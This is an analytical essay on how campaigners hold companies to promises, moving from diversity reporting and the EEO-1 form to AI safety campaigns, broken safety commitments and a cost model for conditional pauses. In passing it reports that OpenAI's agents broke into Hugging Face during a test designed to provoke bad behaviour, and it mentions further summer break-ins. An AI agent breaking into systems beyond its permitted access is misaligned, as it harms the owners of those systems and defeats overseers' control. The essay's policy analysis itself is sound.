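Nobody can say how much of this was due to publication. Women's share of senior management rose by about 5 percentage points in the decade to 2023 across all the companies that file the federal form, and by almost 12 points at Google between 2014 and 2024. But Google started much lower and may define a leader differently.

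A target that Google set in 2020 was also hard to judge. After George Floyd's murder, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to raise the representation of underrepresented groups in leadership by 30 per cent by 2025. By 2024 the Black share of leaders had risen from 2.6 to 5.1 per cent, an increase of 96 per cent, which beat the target. The Hispanic share had risen from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent, an increase of only 16 per cent, so Google missed the target for that group. Fortune could still fairly say that Google's leadership had not changed dramatically.

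#### The retreat

In January 2025 Meta ended its diversity programmes, including those for hiring, training and choosing suppliers. Google dropped its hiring goals the next month. In November Microsoft confirmed that it would not publish its usual diversity report that year. It told HR Brew (2025) that it had moved to "stories, videos, and insights that show inclusion in action", but stories can't show whether the share of Black engineers has gone up or down.

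Companies outside technology were also scaling back their diversity efforts. ESG Dive reported that 21 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had removed or reduced diversity measures or targets in their 2025 filings. The Human Rights Campaign, which rates employers on their treatment of gay and transgender staff, received information from 377 of the Fortune 500 in 2025 but only 131 in 2026.

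Some of the pressure came from conservative campaigners using the same methods as their opponents. Robby Starbuck, one of the best known, told Fox Business that ratings like this one had made companies prove their "ideological loyalty" instead of attending to customers, staff and shareholders (*DEI disclosure participation plummets among major companies as corporate pullback continues*). He also argued that diversity policies put companies out of step with ordinary Americans and hurt their share prices when controversy followed.

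In 2025 a conservative think tank asked Apple's shareholders to end the company's diversity efforts, arguing that these exposed Apple to discrimination claims. Shareholders rejected the proposal, which won about 2.3 per cent of the vote, according to Engadget's *Apple is keeping its DEI program*.

The federal government had much more influence. President Trump ordered agencies in 2025 to act against diversity policies that his administration considered illegal, and the Human Rights Campaign noted that many of the companies that left its index were federal contractors. In 2014, publishing workforce figures had almost no drawbacks for a company, and refusing brought bad press. By 2025, publishing them might lead to an investigation or endanger a contract, and breaking the promise to publish did a company less harm than before.

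Companies seem to have cut disclosure faster than they cut policies. The Human Rights Campaign found no decline in policies among companies that stayed in its index, although those are the companies least likely to have changed. Better evidence comes from an opponent of the campaign, 1792 Exchange, a conservative group that monitors corporate activism. It said in Fox News' *Big business pulls back from LGBTQ corporate rankings in dramatic one-year slide* that some of the underlying policies had survived.

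#### The end of the federal count

In July 2026 the EEOC voted two to one to propose abolishing the EEO-1 form, a workforce demographic report it had required since 1966. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said collecting the data "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination" by pushing them to diversify (Olson 2026, *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting*). She also argued that it conflicts with Supreme Court decisions requiring employers to be "colorblind" (Mondaq, *EEOC Proposes Eliminating Workforce Demographic Data Reports*). In the proposal, the EEOC called the data unnecessary for enforcing the law (Greene 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The EEOC can still demand records from an employer when it investigates a complaint.

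Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that investigators need the figures to find patterns that individual workers can't see. The EEOC has used the figures in some investigations and to set its priorities.

The agency estimated that the EEO-1 and related forms cost about 110,000 filers $273 million a year, or roughly $2,500 each. That is modest for a company the size of Google, but the rule also covers firms with only 100 staff. Lucas's objection is stronger against numerical hiring goals, which can tempt a manager to choose by race, than against counting current employees. But a count can also create pressure to improve the numbers, which is partly why campaigners such as Jackson wanted it.

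The EEOC sent its final rule eliminating EEO-1 reporting to the White House for review on 9 November 2026. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) reported on 4 December that the text was not yet public and that lawsuits were likely. The reporting requirement is still in force, but the EEOC never opened a filing window for the 2025 figures, which were due by 30 September. California, Illinois and Massachusetts have their own reporting rules.

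Losing the form would matter even for companies that want to keep publishing. Every employer has used the same job categories and groups on it, so anyone could compare Google with Intel. Without it, each company could choose the categories that suit it. Jackson's campaign won a promise that companies largely kept for a decade, but the promise depended on a federal rule that the campaign did not control.

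### Signs that a promise is failing

Companies seldom announce that they are breaking a promise, so campaigners have to look for smaller changes, such as a new definition that can improve a figure without changing anybody's circumstances. In 2014 Google counted 2 per cent of its American staff as Black and put another 4 per cent in a separate group for people of two or more races. If half of that group had also counted as Black, the Black share would have doubled to 4 per cent without any new hires. Definitions sometimes need to change, and this one might well be fairer to staff of two or more races. When a definition does change, the company should publish figures under both the old and new versions for a year or two.

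A missed report is easier to notice if somebody wrote down when it was due. Meta published its last diversity report in 2024. When Gazetteer SF asked about future reports, a spokesperson said it "all depends on the legal & policy landscape". An answer like that is a warning sign, and so is a report in a new format that drops a table from the year before.

Promises also fail when the people responsible for them leave. Facebook's auditors had been encouraged by its Responsible Innovation team, a permanent group of engineers, ethicists and other specialists meant to help spot harmful products early. Meta disbanded the team in 2022 and said that most of its members would do similar work elsewhere in the company. Even if they did, a specialist inside a product team usually answers to the person who wants to launch the product, the arrangement the auditors had warned against. Campaigners should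 ask who has taken over a disbanded team's duties and whether that person can delay a launch.

An edited policy is the least noticeable sign that a company is backing away from a commitment. Alphabet's annual reports used to say it was "committed to making diversity, equity, and inclusion part of everything we do". Marketing-Interactive noticed that the sentence was missing from the report for 2024. Google removed its pledge on weapons from its AI principles in the same month that it dropped its hiring goals, and AI developers have since withdrawn some of their safety commitments. Campaigners can catch such edits by saving a dated copy of a policy on the day the company announces it and comparing it with the current version every few months.

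## Applying the record to AI safety campaigns

Most campaigns over the dangers of advanced AI have begun since 2023, and their demands range from publishing a test report to ending development. The table covers the main campaigns aimed at companies.

| Campaign | Main demand | Size | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI at Google DeepMind, 2025 | Keep a promise to explain outside testing | About 60 protesters, later about 60 British parliamentarians | Google denied breaking the promise but named testers for its next major model |
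| The Midas Project, since 2024 | Keep published safety policies | A small staff | Missed deadlines and edits made public |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Leave the non-profit in control | More than 50 organisations, plus former staff and academics | Control kept on paper, with terms agreed with two states |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Stop (Anthropic) or promise a conditional pause (DeepMind) | Three people | No promise |
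| Stop the AI Race, 2026 | A conditional pause | Nearly 200 in March, about 400 in July | No direct reply |
| Statement and protests at Anthropic's listing, November 2026 | Reject Anthropic's conduct, ban self-improving AI | Over 1,000 signatories, about 130 protesters | The listing went ahead |

### Holding companies to their word

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI developers made voluntary safety commitments, which included explaining how governments and other outsiders took part in testing. Google released the Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and about three weeks later published a first safety document that didn't name any outside testers. On 30 June, PauseAI, a group that wants to halt work on the most powerful AI, held a mock trial of Google outside DeepMind's London office. The group asked Google to define when a model counts as released, set a timetable for safety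 reports and name the testers.

In August about 60 British parliamentarians made the same complaint in an open letter. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested the model. When Google released Gemini 3 that November, it named several outside testers. This was part of what PauseAI had asked for, so the campaign may have helped. But Google also had another reason to name them, because California had passed a law in September that would soon require developers to describe the role of outside evaluators.

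The Midas Project, a watchdog founded by Tyler Johnston, saves copies of AI companies' safety policies and reports changes to them. In May 2025 it pointed out that Elon Musk's company xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety policy. xAI published the policy in August. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Such disputes matter more now because a California law requires large developers to follow the policies they publish.

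This kind of work is cheap, but it can provoke the company. During a lawsuit with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Midas and several other critics, asking about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Johnston said Musk wasn't, and that the subpoena had made it hard for Midas to get insurance.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI made the most substantial concessions. It began as a non-profit and later set up a company that the non-profit controlled and that capped investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed turning that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business that must also weigh a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have received shares but lost control of the company.

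More than 50 California charities, foundations and labour groups asked the state's attorney general to step in. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers sent a separate letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. Both officials oversee charities' assets in their states. In May OpenAI said the non-profit would stay in control after all. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, credited the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

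OpenAI completed the change in October 2025 on terms it had agreed with both states. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint and remove its directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making important changes to its governance.

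The coalitions failed to preserve the cap on investors' returns, and critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen argued that the Foundation's control meant little because nearly the same people sat on both boards. Still, two public officials can enforce these terms, which is stronger backing than most promises in earlier campaigns had.

OpenAI was unusually exposed to pressure in 2025. It could not easily restructure over the attorneys general's objections, and the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Microsoft was in a similar position when it promised neutrality towards unions, as regulators were then reviewing its purchase of Activision. Campaigners can't create these moments, but they can prepare for them because companies announce mergers, listings and restructurings months ahead.

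### Hunger strikes, marches and a stock market listing

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of the protest group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices* (Thubron, 2025) reports that he asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier models. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, soon began another hunger strike outside DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say DeepMind would release no more frontier models if the other leading developers also stopped. He ended his strike after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025).

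Trazzi then organised Stop the AI Race, which asks the head of every major AI developer to promise publicly to stop developing frontier models if every other major developer credibly does the same. Financial Express (2026) reports that the companies have not answered the group directly. The group's website cites a January 2026 interview in which Hassabis, asked about a collective pause, said "I think so". Trazzi had wanted a similar statement four months earlier. But the remark doesn't commit DeepMind to anything, and Hassabis may have held the view all along.

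The July march was twice as large as the one in March, but its message was less clear. Some of the 400 marchers were there because of rents, job cuts or the environment, and some wanted companies to restrict all new training. A company that agreed to the conditional pause would have satisfied only part of the crowd.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving rules and racing to build AI that improves itself. At least 80 people signed at first, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and over 1,000 had signed within a week. The signatories included Nobel laureates, and Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe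 AI company?* noted that they included both supporters of faster AI development and people who want to slow it down.

One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged investors to think twice, but they did not appear to do so. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised more than $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at that price and about $1.7 trillion after its debut. Planet Over Profit's *STOP TECH OLIGARCHS*, a call to protest in New York, complained that retirement funds would be forced to buy the shares. If so, Tegmark's appeal had even less chance of working, because a fund that must follow an index can't refuse shares on safety grounds.

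The statement also criticized Anthropic without proposing a remedy the company could adopt. The protesters on listing day were more specific, but they wanted different things. In San Francisco they called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. In New York some held flags reading "FREEZE AI: END ICE, END WAR", according to UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*.

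Estimates of the San Francisco crowd range from three dozen to more than 100. Both may be right, because the lower figure is a count from 11 a.m. and KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* says Stop AI's part of the protest began at noon. Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) puts the crowd at around a hundred. Police arrested four people who had blocked the entrance.

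### What violence does to a lawful campaign

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist. In April 2026 someone reportedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and gunfire was reported nearby within days. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence after the 2025 threat, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law.

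Violence harms its victims and also weakens the sources of pressure that a lawful campaign relies on. AI safety campaigners need the companies' own researchers as allies, and researchers who fear for their safety at work are unlikely to talk openly to protesters. Violence also keeps moderate people away from marches and gives a company a reason to discuss security instead of the campaign's demand. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that a confrontational wing can raise interest in a cause, but that violence can taint the whole movement. Blocking a doorway differs from violence, but Google's response to the Nimbus sit-ins shows that it can also give the company an easy reply.

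### Proving a harm that has not happened

Buolamwini and Gebru counted the faces that a program got wrong. Campaigners who warn that future AI systems could kill people have had to rely on other evidence, because nobody can count deaths that haven't happened.

Some of the evidence comes from AI developers themselves. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years, though he thought the risk from current models was low (TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would not be safe, according to International Business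 Times UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Such admissions are hard for a company to dismiss, although they are informed opinions rather than measurements.

Some people hear AI developers' safety warnings as advertising. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the developers' talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing" in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as military use (republished in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Coxon denied that the warnings were a stunt, and employees would be unlikely to resign over mere marketing. Shoker's point is harder to answer, because a company can agree with a campaign that talks only about extinction and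 still change nothing this year.

Incidents are better evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so campaigners can ask what monitoring was in place and who checked it. Broken promises are better still, because campaigners can prove one by comparing what a company said it would do with what it did. PauseAI only had to show that Google had said it would explain its testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro and hadn't, not that the model was dangerous.

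### Rivals and the promise Anthropic withdrew

Palantir took over Google's work on Project Maven, and AI developers expect rivals to gain in the same way if they slow down. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that each week a company holds back, rivals can win its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy to reserve the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar ones.

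In its September 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, replaced the promise with goals that Anthropic sets, publishes and grades itself. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) points out that investors valued the company at about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The newsletter doesn't claim that one caused the other. But pausing would have cost Anthropic far more in 2026 than in 2023, while breaking the promise still carried no penalty.

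Campaigners had not won this promise, so its end is evidence about how long voluntary commitments last, not about how well campaigns work. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that the promise had always been too narrow because it focused more on future catastrophes than on the errors and misuse of existing chatbots.

Sceptics are probably right that campaigns can't make a developer stop while its competitors continue. They consider this episode conclusive, because if the developer most worried about safety won't bind itself to stop, a few hundred marchers won't make it. But companies have accepted shorter delays. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run for a few weeks after its security incidents in the summer of 2026. The incidents prompted the pause, and no campaign had asked for it, but it shows that a developer can pause briefly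 even in a race.

The race argument is also incomplete when applied to China. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* notes that Chinese developers often copy American models by training their own on those models' output. An American slowdown would therefore probably slow Chinese developers too, though perhaps not by as much.

### Investors and researchers

Shareholders have little control over any of the leading developers. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and the founders' shares dominate the voting at Alphabet. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, those shares let the trust elect a majority of the board.

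Anthropic's trustees therefore matter more to a campaign than its new shareholders. They are a handful of people whose job is to consider the public benefit, and campaigners could ask them to say publicly when they would overrule the managers. But the trustees may not be very independent. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, includes the criticism that the trust and the board are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent.

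The SEC's rule on shareholder proposals requires at least a year's ownership, so anyone who bought Anthropic shares at the listing can't file a proposal until November 2027. The SEC may have abolished the rule by then.

Researchers have much more influence. Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-related departures or group statements at leading developers since 2023. Coxon's resignation attracted more attention than the others partly because senior colleagues who were staying confirmed what he said. Within days Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk said they agreed. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. That commitment may prove more useful than the essay because outsiders can check whether evaluators get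 the access.

Only part of the credit can go to the resignation, because Anthropic had already called in June for the option to slow or pause frontier development, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported, and more than 1,100 AI workers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Nearly half of the signatories on a 28 July copy of the list, 533, were from Anthropic, the company that campaigners attack most. Another 330 were from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

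Many of these employees won't use their leverage to make their own employer stop. The Maven engineers thought Google's withdrawal would do some good, or at least no harm. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. Someone who believes that will think a strike at Anthropic would help a worse company. OpenAI staff have a more ordinary reason for caution, since the company dismissed three safety researchers in October.

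### An audit and a conditional pause

The inequality C + K < p × L, which compares the cost of conceding with the expected loss from refusing, can show how differently a company might treat two demands. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose campaigners want an AI developer to publish an outside audit of its safety testing. If the developer refuses, the campaign has a 20 per cent chance of lasting. A lasting campaign would cost the developer $400 million in lost staff, lost customers and delay, so the expected loss from refusing is $80 million. The audit would cost $30 million for the auditors and the staff who help them, and the developer fears that agreeing would lead to further demands costing $20 million. It agrees because the total of $50 million is less than the expected loss from refusing.

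Suppose the auditors could also delay a release, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of a delay costing $600 million. That adds an expected cost of $60 million, which raises the total to $110 million, and the company refuses. But the power to delay a release would protect people most directly. Campaigners might do better to win the published audit first and ask for the power to delay once the company is used to working with auditors.

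A campaign could not come close to forcing one company to pause alone for six months. If the pause cost $20 billion, a campaign with the same 20 per cent chance of lasting would have to threaten about $100 billion of damage.

A conditional pause looks much cheaper, because the company stops only if its rivals do. If q is the chance that all of them join, the expected cost of the promise is q times the cost of pausing. Suppose a shared pause would cost each company $5 billion, less than a lone pause because nobody loses customers to a rival. Suppose also that each of five rivals independently has a 40 per cent chance of joining.

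| Rivals already committed | Chance that all join (q) | Expected cost of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $51 million |
| One | 2.6% | $128 million |
| Two | 6.4% | $320 million |
| Three | 16% | $800 million |
| Four | 40% | $2 billion |
| Five | 100% | $5 billion |

The first company to sign expects to lose $51 million. Further demands add $20 million, and the total of $71 million is low enough that it agrees. But its signature achieves very little, because the chance of a pause is still only 1 per cent. The promise would cost a second company $128 million, so it refuses. If it signed anyway, the first company's promise would also become more expensive, giving that company a reason to back out. Anthropic kept its unilateral promise while it was cheap and later dropped it, and a company could do the same with a conditional promise.

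The table leaves out what a company would gain from the pause. If its leaders think that slowing down would make a disaster less likely, and value that reduction in risk at B, the expected cost is q × ($5 billion − B). If B is above $5 billion, every new signature makes the promise more attractive. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A leader who believes that should be glad to sign, so the demand is a fair test of whether executives mean what they say.

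AI companies may have honest reasons to hesitate. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and a company that stops in good faith loses a lot if another cheats. Anthropic's spokesperson asked for a "lawful, verifiable way" to pace releases, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean stopping.

There is almost no chance at the moment that every major developer will agree to pause. Zuckerberg has opposed an industry-wide slowdown. Stop the AI Race's demand covers every major developer in the world, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls to slow down as "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. A company's promise to pause if others do is more useful if it specifies which companies have to join and how they would check on each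 other. OpenAI says it has discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), so campaigners could ask the three companies to publish their conditions for pausing.

### Whether to press the most candid company

Rainforest Action Network (RAN) chose Ford over General Motors because Ford had one famous brand, a sympathetic chairman and a broken pledge. Anthropic fits that description closely, so by the logic of earlier campaigns it is the obvious AI developer to target.

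The blogger Scott Alexander thinks this would be a mistake. In *Against SURA* (2026), he prefers a global pause but wants a fallback in case it never comes, in which the developers that take safety seriously stay ahead of the rest, then stop at the last safe moment and use their lead to do safety research. If a campaign got only those developers to stop early, they would lose their lead to companies that care less about safety. Tyler Johnston's worry that such attacks make companies less open also applies here.

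The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* argues nearly the opposite: Anthropic has escaped criticism because safety researchers regard it as the responsible developer and depend on it for jobs and money. It also calls Anthropic's leaders roughly the field's sole funder. That is too strong, because the foundation Coefficient Giving has paid for much of the field for years. But Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, so the dependence will probably grow. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who joined the listing-day protest, thinks people in the field worry too much about going too far. Her *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) describes stopping AI too much as a tiny danger compared with stopping it too little.

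Amodei answered another critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made. It had supported California's safety law, delayed its Mythos model, refused the Pentagon's terms and declined to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that these were large sacrifices but thinks circumstances forced several of them. Calvin's list of criticisms included the dropped promise to pause, enormous purchases of computing power and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws.

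Both lists can be accurate, but they don't show whether pressure makes Anthropic behave better. It is too early to tell whether the November statement has made the company less open. Alexander's objection is strong against a demand that Anthropic stop while its rivals continue, but weak against a request that it publish an audit or withdraw a lobbying position, because rivals gain almost nothing when Anthropic agrees to such a request.

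### The comparison with genetically modified crops

Campaigners who hope to halt a technology often look to Europe in the late 1990s. Protesters there occupied offices, destroyed test fields and pressed supermarkets to drop genetically modified (GM) food. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and the other big British supermarkets followed by spring 1999. That June, several governments began blocking all new approvals, which amounted to a European moratorium. GM field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

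*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates that protest made the moratorium 30 to 50 percentage points more likely. The estimate is the personal judgement of someone who had taken part in AI protests, but the history does show that fairly small groups can help stop a profitable product when worried shoppers and governments are on their side.

Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at almost no cost, because the ingredients saved them little and made no difference that shoppers could notice. AI developers would have more to give up, since more than a billion people use AI and developers expect enormous profits from the next models. Users can switch chatbots, as QuitGPT showed, but they usually switch to another frontier developer. European governments could also keep GM crops out of their fields without anyone else's agreement. By 2018 farmers grew them on less than 0.1 million hectares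 in Europe, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. That suited Europeans who didn't want to grow or eat them. Similar local restrictions on AI would do little to reassure people who fear a system that could do harm from anywhere.

Unrelated scares, including mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, helped turn Europeans against GM food. In 2023 AI campaigners had no such events and few political allies. By late 2026 they had the break-ins, Coxon's resignation and calls for a slowdown from politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon. The comparison with the GM campaign has therefore become more hopeful for them politically, but it remains poor commercially.

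### Laws and outside auditors

A law also binds the rivals ready to take a company's place, at least within one country, and a company can't drop it by revising its own policy. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues that the money AI safety supporters will soon have should go to a wide range of political groups, so that Congress can act when it needs to.

Legislation has also had failures. California's 2025 law makes developers report safety incidents within 15 days, but it didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, because that happened during a test designed to provoke bad behaviour. Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington* reports that opposition from an industry-backed political fund weakened both that law and a similar one in New York. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Four advocacy groups sued five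 AI developers on 12 November over the danger of losing control of AI, but the case has barely begun.

Corporate campaigns and legislation can also help each other. The attorneys general turned the coalitions' complaints about OpenAI into enforceable terms, and California's law gives some legal weight to The Midas Project's comparisons of company policies.

Officials sometimes secure what campaigners want before campaigners do. Six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Campaigners have wanted outside audits for years, but the accord owes more to the summer's break-ins, the public alarm that followed Coxon's resignation and an administration that preferred a voluntary deal to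 new laws. Campaigns may have added to the alarm, though no one has shown that any of them produced the accord.

The agreement does change what a campaign can usefully ask for. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due only at the end of January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, and hiring an auditor doesn't oblige a company to publish anything. But a company that is already paying for an audit has one less reason to refuse to publish the results. In the worked example, most of the $30 million would be spent whether or not the campaign succeeded, so the company's only remaining reason to refuse would be fear of what readers would find.
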